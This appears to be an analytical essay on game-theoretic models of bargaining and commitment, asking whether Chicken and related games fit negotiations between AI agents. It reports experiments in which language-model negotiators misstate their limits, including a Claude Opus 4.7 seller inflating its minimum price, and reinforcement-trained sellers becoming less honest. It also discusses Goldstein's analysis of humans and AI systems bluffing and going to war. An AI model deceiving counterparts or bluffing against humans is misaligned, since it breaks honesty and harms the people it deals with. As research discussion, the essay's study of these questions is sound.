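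The average delay in this example is about 0.31/*r*, or roughly three years. Fearon's article gives about 1/*r*, but that is how long the winner would have been prepared to hold out on average, not the time until the loser quits. His main conclusion holds with either figure, because both grow as the states become more patient.

One-shot Chicken cannot include such a signal, because the players choose once and learn about each other only afterward. Adding private costs to the payoff table, as Baliga and Sjöström do, does not by itself change this, because neither player can revise its estimate of the other by watching it hold out.

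The war of attrition, like ordinary Chicken, often fails to predict who wins. Fearon's example has a neat solution because he looks for an equilibrium in which both states follow the same rule. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that the game usually has a continuum of equilibria when both sides have private information. In some cases these equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other, which the model does not determine.

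It is also unclear whether the standoff would survive if the parties could propose compromises. When both sides know everything and can make any offer, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. With private information, Fearon found no clear theoretical answer. In some equilibria the delay shrinks to nothing as the parties lose less by waiting, and in others it grows without limit. He notes that for labour strikes, at least, war-of-attrition models tended to fit the data better than models with a smooth sequence of offers.

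### A small chance of stubbornness

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, give the best reason to expect a war of attrition even when the parties can propose any split. In their model, each player has a small chance of being stubborn, and the other player doesn't know whether they are. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less.

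Ordinary players then have a reason to imitate stubborn ones. Suppose both sides have opened with incompatible demands and one proposes a compromise. A stubborn player would never do that, so the proposal reveals that the player who made it is ordinary. The other side now has every reason to keep insisting, and the player who proposed the compromise does best to give in at once. Proposing a compromise is therefore almost the same as surrendering, so each player's only real options at any moment are to stick to its opening demand or concede to the other's. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds whatever the rules about who makes offers and when, provided both sides can make them often.

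Lecture notes by Levin (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, give formulas that fit the earlier example. Suppose both agents insist on 60 out of 100, and a delayed deal loses value at 5% a day. An agent that concedes gets 40, so each day of delay reduces that by about 2, and each agent again concedes at a rate of 0.1 a day. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, every ordinary agent will have conceded by day 46. The agents never agree only if both are stubborn, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

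Unlike the ordinary war of attrition, this game has only one equilibrium once the players have made their demands, so it can be used to predict who gives way. Suppose one agent discounts at 10% a day and the other at 5%. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, then under Levin's formula the impatient agent concedes immediately 90% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.01%, this rises to 99%. Delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rarer, because the weaker side sees that it would lose and gives in at once.

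Two equally patient agents that each demand 60 are an exception. Neither is weaker, so neither has to give in at the start, and the delay remains however rare stubbornness is. But if agents can choose among many opening demands, they have less reason to both demand 60. Abreu and Gul show that, as stubbornness becomes very rare, the agents' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. Equally patient agents would then get half each, and an agent that discounts twice as fast as the other would get a third.

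Human subjects behave at least roughly like this. In a laboratory version of the game, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people copied the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced, and that other subjects conceded to them in their opening demands.

Abreu and Gul's result partly supports using the two small games as models, since it reduces a negotiation over any split to a choice between holding firm and yielding. But this reduction applies only after the players have chosen their demands, and the outcome then depends on patience and reputation, which a Chicken payoff table leaves out. The result also suggests that a few inflexible AI agents could be enough to cause such a standoff. If some deployed agents had a rule never to go below a certain price, and nobody could tell which ones, the flexible agents would have reason to pretend they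 had the same rule.

### Why the parties cannot just reveal their limits

Fighting and waiting waste value, so there is usually some deal that both sides would have preferred. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon found essentially two reasons why states with sensible leaders miss such deals. Either the states have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

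The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 illustrates the first answer. Many Russians had contempt for the Japanese army. According to the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, this may have been partly because of the army's policy of secrecy. Japan's leaders were far from sure of winning. If Russia had known more about the Japanese army, it might have offered better terms, but revealing an army's strengths may also reduce them.

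In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's framework to a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. The two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so the two sides could divide the whole pot in a way that leaves both better off than fighting.

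This argument assumes that the two sides agree about *p*. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the pot. If A thinks it would win 70% of the time, it wants at least 0.56 of the pot. If B thinks A would win only 40% of the time, B wants at least 0.48. The two demands add up to 1.04, more than the whole pot, so no peaceful division satisfies both. At this level of destruction, war becomes possible once the two sides' estimates of *p* differ by more than 25 percentage points.

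Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into odds of victory. There has never been a war between them to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place over computer networks instead of territory. People also have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals, and systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

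Goldstein acknowledges that these points show only that the outcome would be hard to predict. Two sides that were equally unsure might still agree on the odds. He therefore adds that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may refuse to believe an AI system could be a serious opponent. Bluffing would also work better than usual when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against.

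The argument applies less well to two AI systems. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may interpret evidence similarly, which removes one source of disagreement. Capabilities would still be hard to measure. The systems would also still have an incentive to bluff, because even identical systems may act for owners with different limits.

Time also matters for Fearon's second answer. If AI systems are becoming more capable, humans have to expect them to demand better terms later, and may prefer to fight while humans are still stronger. Some deals would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the examples of an agreement that lets AI systems improve themselves and one that gives humans an off-switch. A single round of Chicken cannot represent this problem, because it has no later round in which the side that has grown stronger could reopen the deal.

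### Language models with private limits

In two experiments from 2026, language models bargained over several rounds without knowing each other's limits. The larger one, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. A buyer and a seller took turns for up to ten rounds and made binding offers separately from their messages. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the right result was no deal, but the agents did not know which negotiations these were.

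Where a deal was possible, the models reached one between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. The toughest bargainer was OpenAI's o3. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than any other seller. It captured 77% of the gain and still closed 95.6% of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had the smallest share of the gain (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). Starting high and then coming down was the most successful strategy here, but a player in one-shot Chicken cannot use it.

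*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) also studied honesty. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played both buyer and seller in 320 negotiations over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The experiment varied who knew the other side's limit.

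The models made a deal in at least 97.5% of cases under every condition, but the test was easy because a price of $2.10 for a kilogram of rice always suited both sides. The seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The agents had enough information to work out that $2.10 was acceptable to both, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' agents could not be sure that any acceptable price existed.

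Even so, the agents misled each other. GPT-5.2 scored their honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30, and got that price.

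Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will do better, but in this experiment the side that did not know the other's limit took between 58% and 70% of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side moving towards it. The informed agents' misleading claims did not make up for this.

When both sides had full information, the models still closed at least 98.8% of their deals. In the auctions of Erdogan and colleagues, by contrast, full information reduced the gains agents captured to less than two thirds. Those agents named one price and could not revise it. The models and markets also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but some failures in one-shot games may occur because the agents cannot try again.

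Training on bargaining payoffs made the results worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its own side's gain. When they trained only the seller, it got higher prices but became less honest, and its deal rate fell by 13 or 28 percentage points, depending on the training algorithm. With one algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

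They also trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour instead of settling on an even split, and the agents reached fewer deals. In the condition where only the buyer knew both limits, pairs of trained agents captured 83.1% of the possible gains, compared with 90.0% for untrained pairs. The largest loss, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. The agents' prices became more extreme, while their messages remained polite and vague throughout.

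Reinforcement learning does not always push in this direction. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small models to imitate negotiations by a stronger one, which roughly doubled their share of the gain in most cases but usually reduced the number of deals they closed. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter seller closed 49.3% of its deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99.0%, but the seller's share of the gain fell back to about 40%, almost exactly its starting level. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the seller had little reason to refuse a bad deal.

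Neither experiment penalized agents for delay, so neither tested the war of attrition itself. Because an agent lost nothing by holding out until the last round, its persistence was poor evidence of its limit. The road negotiations of Zhou and colleagues did penalize delay, but some of those agents had instructions to be aggressive, so their failures may have had little to do with the penalty.

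## Whether fixed splits distort the picture: the Nash demand game

Chicken and battle of the sexes also fix in advance which deals the parties can reach. In the Nash demand game, each player can ask for any share, but both still move once, simultaneously, and with full knowledge of the payoffs. Because only the available deals change, comparing the games shows how much the fixed splits matter.

### Any split can be an equilibrium

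Two players divide something worth 1 by demanding shares *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Each player gets its demand if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, and both get 0 otherwise.

Suppose player 2 demands 30%. Player 1 does best by demanding 70%, because a smaller demand gives up part of the pie and a larger one leaves both with nothing. By the same reasoning, 30% is player 2's best reply to 70%. This holds for any two demands that add up to exactly 100%, so every such pair is a Nash equilibrium, even 99/1. Both players demanding everything is also an equilibrium, though a wasteful one. Both get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

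Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't help much. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) give the example of Jack, who demands 90% because he expects Jill to demand 10%, and Jill, who demands 75% because she expects Jack to demand 25%. Each has made the best choice given what they expect, but their demands add up to more than 100%, so both get nothing.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution to bargaining problems in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version published in 1953, he picked out one equilibrium by "smoothing" the demand game. In the smoothed game, demands that slightly exceed the total don't always fail, but the probability of failure rises quickly as the excess grows, as if the players were slightly unsure how large the total is.

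To see why this favours an equal split, suppose the players are at 70/30 and each extra percentage point of demand adds a 2% chance that the deal fails. By asking for one more point, the player with 30 gains about 1 point and loses 2% of 30, or 0.6, so it should ask. The player with 70 would gain the same 1 point but lose 1.4, so it should ask for less. The added risk depends only on the total of the two demands, so it is the same for both players, but the player with the larger share has more to lose. Only when their shares are equal does neither player want to change its demand.

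Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, work with a formula for the smoothing. If the demands add up to *s* > 1, they succeed with probability

exp(−(*s* − 1)²/*ε*)

where a smaller *ε* means less uncertainty. The game then has a single equilibrium, at which *s*(*s* − 1) = *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, demands totalling 110% would succeed 37% of the time. Each player demands 50.5%, and the deal fails about 1% of the time. As *ε* shrinks to zero, both demands approach 50%. When the players value the outcomes differently, the same method selects the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over no agreement.

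In a 1950s textbook on game theory, Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics of Nash's smoothing method but did not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel object more specifically that the equal split was built into the smoothing. They show that if the same excess is riskier for one player than for the other, smoothing can select any efficient split. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the result is 60/40. The shape of the uncertainty matters too. If the total were equally likely to be anything from 95 to 105, every division of 95 that gave each player more than 10 would still be an equilibrium. Smoothing therefore gives a reason to expect equal division only between players who face the same risk from overreaching.

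### The two small games inside the demand game

Now suppose each player can make only one of two demands, a high one, *H*, which is more than half, or a low one, 1 − *H*. If both demands are high, neither player gets anything. If one is high and the other low, they add up to exactly 1, so each player gets what they demanded. If both demands are low, 2*H* − 1 is left over, and the modeller has to decide what happens to it.

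| Rule for two low demands | Each player gets | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| They share the remainder equally | ½ | Chicken |
| The remainder is wasted | 1 − *H* | On the border of Chicken |
| Neither gets anything | 0 | Battle of the sexes |

Under the first rule, each player's payoffs from best to worst are *H*, ½, 1 − *H* and 0, which is the order in Chicken. Holding firm means demanding *H*, and yielding means demanding 1 − *H*.

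The demand game defined above uses the second rule. A player who demands little gets 1 − *H* whatever the other does, whereas in Chicken a player who yields gets more if the other yields too. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, find it strange that two players would agree and then throw away part of the pie, and they prefer rules that hand out all of it.

Under the third rule, the players succeed only if one demands much and the other little, as in battle of the sexes. *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2024) calls a bargaining game with this rule a contract game. The rule suits deals that count only if both parties write down the same division of the whole.

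The payoff tables that AI researchers use are examples of these games. In Stastny and colleagues' version of battle of the sexes, the players get 3 and 2 if they meet, which is a 60/40 split of 5. Some payoffs in Clifton's Chicken table are negative, but adding 10 to every payoff makes them all non-negative without changing anyone's incentives. Two drivers who swerve then get 10 each, and two who crash get 0. If only one swerves, the driver who holds firm gets 11 and the other gets 9, which is a 55/45 split of 20.

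### One number determines how often conflict occurs

In the Chicken version, let *q* be the probability that the other player demands *H*. The two options pay, on average:

- Low demand: ½(1 − *q*) + (1 − *H*)*q*
- High demand: *H*(1 − *q*)

These are equal when *q* = 2*H* − 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore makes the high demand with probability 2*H* − 1, and they clash with probability (2*H* − 1)². The same method gives the results for the other two rules. In battle of the sexes, the players also fail to agree when both make the low demand.

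| Available split | No deal in Chicken | No deal if the remainder is wasted | No deal in battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 1% | 3.3% | 50.5% |
| 60/40 | 4% | 11.1% | 52% |
| 75/25 | 25% | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| 90/10 | 64% | 79.0% | 82% |

In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, conflict is rare if the researcher chooses a 60/40 split but is the usual outcome with a 90/10 split. The demand game gives no reason to prefer either split. The rule for two low demands, which differs between Chicken and battle of the sexes, matters just as much. As the split approaches equality, conflict in Chicken disappears, but players of battle of the sexes still fail to coordinate about half the time.

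The choice of *H* also explains why a worse crash makes conflict so much rarer in Clifton's table. If the crash means a loss of 100 instead of 10, the game becomes a 50.5/49.5 split of 200. If the gap between the two deals had grown in proportion to the stakes, the chance of a crash would have stayed at 1%.

Connell and Rasmusen show that this dependence on *H* can persist even when the players can make any demand. Suppose each player expects the other to demand 70% with probability 0.4 and 30% with probability 0.6, and that they share any remainder equally. A demand of 30 or 70 then earns 42 on average. A demand of 50 earns only 36, because it fails whenever the other player demands 70. No other demand earns more than 42, so the two-demand equilibrium survives, along with its 16% chance of conflict. There is an equilibrium like this for every *H*.

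Players can also randomise over a whole range of demands. When the remainder is wasted, Connell and Rasmusen find an equilibrium in which each player demands exactly 40% two thirds of the time and otherwise picks something between 40% and 60%. By their formulas, the players then fail to agree 7% of the time, compared with 11% when they can demand only 40 or 60. Each still expects a payoff of 40, because the gain from fewer clashes is offset by leaving more of the pie unclaimed. Connell and Rasmusen suggest that the two-demand version may be good enough for applied work. This gives some support for using the small games, but only when players randomise.

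### The missing middle option

The most damaging thing about fixed splits is that they leave out the demand for exactly half. Adding it to the 60/40 version of Chicken gives this table, in which the players still share any remainder equally:

| | Demand 40 | Demand 50 | Demand 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 40** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 | 40, 60 |
| **Demand 50** | 55, 45 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

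The players can now get 50 each in two ways. If both demand 40, either can gain by demanding more, so this is not an equilibrium. If both demand 50, a player who switches to 60 gets nothing and one who switches to 40 gets 45, so neither has a reason to change. Ordinary Chicken doesn't let a player insist on half. Players split evenly only if both yield, and a player who yields gets just 40 if the opponent holds firm.

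The lack of an equal split matters more than having only two options. A finer grid without the middle would only add more lopsided deals, such as 55/45 and 52/48, for the players to fight over. According to Alexander and Skyrms, people in experiments who play the demand game from equal positions always split equally, so leaving out the half removes the deal that people choose. A researcher who sees agents crash in Chicken can't tell whether they would also have crashed if an equal split had been available.

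Adding the option to demand 50 doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Both 60/40 splits are still equilibria in the larger table. So is the old mixed equilibrium, because against an opponent who demands 60 a fifth of the time and 40 otherwise, demanding 50 earns 44, while demanding 40 or 60 earns 48. The added option also doesn't help if both agents have committed to demanding 60% before seeing the other's demand.

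### Punishment in proportion to the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, uses the middle option to argue that advanced AI systems need not crash. It describes two systems that each commit to a demand without looking at the other's. It compares this to Chicken with an added option, swerving just far enough to miss someone who swerves equally far. If both choose that option, they waste nothing.

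The post also changes what happens when demands overlap. In the demand game, two demands of 51% destroy the whole pie. In the post, each side instead commits to a limited punishment. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. The calculation goes like this:

1. Each side takes 50% and loses 1% to the other's punishment, which leaves 49%.
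2. Each is now 2% short of its target, so each destroys 1% of the other's share, which leaves 48%.
3. Each has fallen further short and destroys a little more, and so on until both have 47%.

An overlap of 2% therefore wastes 6% of the pie. If both sides used the same rule with larger demands, they would still lose three times the overlap. Two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds would leave nothing. The loss is small only if the two sides have nearly agreed already. The author expects superintelligent systems to guess each other's demands well enough for that.

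Each side has to punish the other for punishing it, because otherwise a side would risk nothing by demanding too much. If the side demanding 51% only removed what the other took beyond 49%, the other could demand 70% in the hope that its opponent would accept 30%, and still be sure of 49%. Under the full rule, the side demanding 70% ends up with 28% and the side demanding 51% with 9%.

Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw in the larger argument. The argument doesn't rule out an exception under which a system gives in to an opponent that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. But if systems adopt it, these opponents win after all, and systems may again benefit from hurrying to commit. The author kept only the narrower claim that the rule stops a small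 overlap from becoming a disaster once both sides have committed.

The arithmetic behind that claim is correct, and it shows that the sudden collapse at 100% in the demand game is also an assumption. A Chicken table makes the same assumption, since it gives one payoff for a clash however close the two demands were. But the 47% result requires both sides to have adopted compatible punishments, and they might disagree about those just as they disagree about how to divide the pie.

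### Stakes that nobody can divide

Defenders of the small games can reply that some stakes can't be divided. Bilancini and colleagues make this case for models with few splits, giving houses, cars and paintings as examples. They add that people find simple fractions more salient than complicated ones, so bargainers may consider only a few splits even when many are possible.

Fearon listed indivisible stakes as a possible cause of war between rational states. Clifton recounts an answer that the political scientist Robert Powell gave in 2006, which is that a lottery can divide what the parties cannot. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each, the first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each of them *c*. Their expected payoffs are:

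- From war: *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*
- From a lottery with the same odds: *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*

Both countries save *c* by holding the lottery instead of fighting. If the territory is worth 100, the first country would win a war 70% of the time, and war costs each country 15, then the first country expects 55 from fighting and 70 from the lottery. The second expects 15 from fighting and 30 from the lottery. Clifton suggests that AI systems could run a single simulated war, using a simulator that both sides trust, and give the territory to the winner. He concludes that indivisible stakes are a less plausible cause of conflict than private information or the inability to make credible promises.

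Lotteries weaken the case for fixed splits, because the chance of getting a good can be divided even when the good can't. Two parties who want the same painting can each demand a 50% or 60% chance of getting it, which returns them to the demand game. A fair coin toss gives them the middle option that fixed splits leave out.

The lottery has to be binding, though. In the example, a country that loses the draw gets nothing, while going to war would still give the weaker country an expected 15 and the stronger one 55, so either would rather fight than accept a loss. The parties also have to agree on *p*, which is difficult if each has private information about its own strength. If they can't meet these conditions, a table with two lopsided deals may describe an indivisible dispute quite well.

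### What populations and learners settle on

Game theory doesn't determine which equilibrium players of the demand game will reach, so researchers have simulated populations that find one by trial and error. Alexander and Skyrms had simulated agents divide ten dimes with random partners, and any dimes left unclaimed were wasted. In each generation, a demand became more common if it had earned more than average and less common if it had earned less, a rule known as the replicator dynamics. They ran the simulation 100,000 times from random starting points.

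| Where the population ended up | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| A mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| A mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| A mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| A mix of 1 and 9 | 38 |

Equal division won most often, but nearly 38% of the runs ended in an unequal mix. In the mix of 4 and 6, two thirds of the agents demand 4 and one third demand 6, as in the mixed equilibrium of the 60/40 game with a wasted remainder. A ninth of the meetings are between two agents who demand 6, and these end with no deal. Everyone averages 4 dimes when they could have had 5. The agents could demand half at the start, but that demand disappeared, leaving a game with two demands on the border of Chicken. This is some of the best evidence for the small games, because the learning process produced the fixed splits and the modeller did not impose them.

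Populations can escape from such a mix if agents occasionally try a random demand. Peyton Young proved in 1993 that, as these random demands become rarer, a population of similar agents spends almost all of its time at equal division in the long run. Escaping may take a very long time, however. Alexander and Skyrms point out that 1,334 of the agents who demand 6 would have to try 5 at the same time to move a population of 10,000 out of a mix of 4 and 6.

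Equal division spreads much more easily when agents deal with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. When strangers drawn afresh each generation replaced the neighbours, the figure fell to about 68%, so the advantage came from location, not the copying rule. At the edge of a patch of fair agents, an agent demanding 6 clashes with its three fair neighbours and earns at most 30 dimes. The fair agents it faces earn 35, and those behind them earn 40, so the fair demand spreads outward.

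Labels have the opposite effect. Axtell, Epstein and Young gave simulated agents arbitrary tags that did not affect payoffs but that other agents could see and remember. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) recounts that one group could come to demand the high share whenever it met the other, while the other demanded the low share. These demands add up to the whole amount, so no agent gains by departing from the norm alone. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, explains that equal sharing still wins in the long run in this model, but that unequal norms can last a long time first. If AI agents can tell which company's model they are dealing with, the company's name could serve as a tag.

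Young's result also changes if one population has more information. In his model, agents look at a sample of past deals and choose the best reply to it. If payoffs are proportional to shares and one side samples twice as many deals as the other, the side with the larger sample ends up with about two thirds of the pie.

Young allowed many possible splits. Bilancini and colleagues allowed only three demands, for half, more than half and less than half, and found that the long-run outcome depends on which unequal split is available. With the same two-to-one difference in samples, the dividing line is about 71/29 under their formulas. If the unequal option is 80/20, the populations settle on equal division, but if it is 60/40, they settle on that split in favour of the better-informed side. The modeller's choice of splits therefore affects the result even when equal division is an option. The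 way agents make mistakes also affects it. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) found that the selected split can differ from the Nash bargaining solution when agents err deliberately instead of by accident.

In all these models, agents start with a list of possible demands. Freeborn (2022), in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*, calls such a list artificial and studies two learners who have to invent their own demands. At first, each can demand only everything or nothing. The learners occasionally try a new random demand, and they repeat a demand more often the more it has earned. Two AI systems that train together are more like this pair of learners than like a large population.

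The learners did invent compromises. In 10,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each, the average demand was 46% and the average payoff 42%, with about 15% of the pie wasted. Some of the waste was probably pie that nobody claimed, since the average demands add up to only 92%. But a player's average demand fell between 40% and 60% only 49% of the time, and the gap between the two players' payoffs averaged 20% of the pie. Freeborn's later paper, *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games*, describes how learners get stuck in "traps", where a demand that has often succeeded becomes so likely that the learner rarely tries anything else, even when a fairer or less wasteful split is available.

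## Whether it matters who commits first, and how firmly

In both Chicken and the demand game, the players choose at the same time. The Chicken table therefore leaves out the earlier move of throwing out the steering wheel, which removes the driver's option to swerve. To include that move, a modeller has to decide who can make it first and how hard it is to undo.

### One player moves first

In the 60/40 version of Chicken, two players who yield get 50 each and two who hold firm get nothing. Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move. If player 1 holds firm, player 2 gets 40 by yielding and nothing by holding firm, so it yields. If player 1 yields, player 2 holds firm and gets 60. Player 1 therefore holds firm, and the players never clash. In battle of the sexes, the first player likewise goes to the concert it prefers, and the other follows.

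When the players move in turn, Chicken becomes a coarse version of the ultimatum game, in which the proposer can name any split. A responder that cares only about its own payoff accepts any offer above zero, so the standard prediction is that the proposer keeps almost everything. The Chicken table fixes the first mover's payoff at 60, which understates how much a player could gain by moving first.

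People don't play the ultimatum game as the theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that proposers in experiments offer 40% to 50% on average, and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. Language models can come much closer to the theory, as the GPT-5.1 sellers did in Erdogan and colleagues' one-offer negotiations.

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested the effect of commitment. Pairs of subjects divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could announce a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In theory, this shifts the advantage to the responder, who should insist on 10 euros, but in practice responders insisted on about half. When both sides could commit simultaneously, both tended to commit to half. In the later rounds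 they wasted almost nothing, while subjects in the ordinary ultimatum game were still losing a significant part of the money to rejected offers. Being able to commit therefore reduced conflict in this experiment, but people committed to an equal split, which is not an option in Chicken.

### Binding offers sent by letter

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer could say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the statement true through an enforceable bet with a third party, in which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller could pay the third party to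 cancel the bet.

Schelling then sets such practical difficulties aside and supposes that everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer and the seller know each other's limits, whoever makes a binding offer first wins. But if they have to bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer as soon as the writer signs it, and the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer who signs for $16,000 can't know whether the seller has already signed for $19,000. If the seller has, there is no sale, even if both would have accepted a price in between.

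Chicken represents this situation well if its two options are to sign and to wait. A party that signs alone gets the better deal, two parties that sign get nothing, and two that wait can still haggle. Simultaneous Chicken has no earlier move in which a player could commit, but it can model that earlier move itself, with each player choosing whether to commit without seeing the other's choice. It leaves out how much each party demands and the possibility that a party will back down after signing.

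Schelling adds that a party gains an advantage if others know it cannot receive messages, because nobody can deter it by committing first. An agent that cannot change its instructions offers its owner a similar advantage. In Anthropic's trial, where the owners could not intervene, an agent with a fixed price limit would have committed its owner to that limit if the other side knew about it.

### Demands with an unknown cost of backing down

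The first formal model of Schelling's idea came from Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a slightly simpler version:

1. Both parties announce demands at the same time.
2. If the demands add up to more than the total, each party learns what backing down would cost it, but not what it would cost the other.
3. Each party then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both accept, they share the excess equally. If both stick, they get nothing.

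Backing down would lose a party either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, and a party facing the larger loss never backs down. Each party makes a large demand, hoping that it will turn out to be unable to retreat while the other is free to.

For example, suppose that both parties demand 60 out of 100 and that each has a 20% chance of a high cost. Two parties with no cost of backing down then face exactly the payoffs of 60/40 Chicken. If a party with no cost expects its opponent to stick only when the opponent's cost is high, its options pay, on average:

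- Accept: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48
- Stick: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

It has no reason to refuse, so the talks fail only when both parties have high costs, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The mixed equilibrium of 60/40 Chicken has the same 4% chance of a clash and the same expected payoff of 48. But here, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, nobody has to randomise, because private costs determine who holds firm.

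The demands also depend on how likely a high cost is. If that probability rises to 40%, the model has an equilibrium in which both parties demand 70 and the talks fail 16% of the time. Dutta proves that for any probability *q* of a high cost, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. A two-by-two table can reproduce the choice between accepting and sticking, and the rate at which talks fail, but it cannot explain why the parties demanded 60 or 70.

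Disagreement is sometimes less likely when both parties learn what backing down would cost each of them before they decide whether to do it. Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither could be sure whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave in. Dutta finds that disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium if the costs can take any value in a range, the parties observe them with a little noise, and both parties turn out to have the same cost.

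### Better devices, more conflict

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), the parties do not choose whether to back down. Each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, regardless of the demands, and a party whose attempt fails must give way to an opponent whose commitment holds.

A party then has no reason to moderate an excessive demand, so both parties try to claim everything. If the other side's commitment also holds, any overlap between the demands causes a conflict. If it doesn't hold, the other side has to accept whatever is left.

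Suppose that each attempt succeeds half the time, that attempts cost almost nothing, and that two parties without binding commitments split 100 equally. The expected payoffs are:

| | Make no attempt | Try to claim everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Make no attempt** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **Try to claim everything** | 75, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |

The choice of whether to try to commit is a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken, because each party does better by trying, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither tried. If both try and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of conflict is *q*², which is 25% here. If a better commitment device raises *q* to 90%, the chance of conflict rises to 81% and each party's expected payoff falls to 9.5.

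The game turns into Chicken only when commitments never fail. A party facing a commitment that is sure to hold gains nothing by making its own, so even a small cost of attempting one is enough to make it give way. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes in this case, which correspond to the three equilibria of Chicken. In two of them, one party takes everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely. If an attempt costs 1 in the example, each party attempts to commit 98% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and they end up in conflict 96% of the time. The claims in Baliga and Sjöström's model are also perfectly firm, because nobody can withdraw them.

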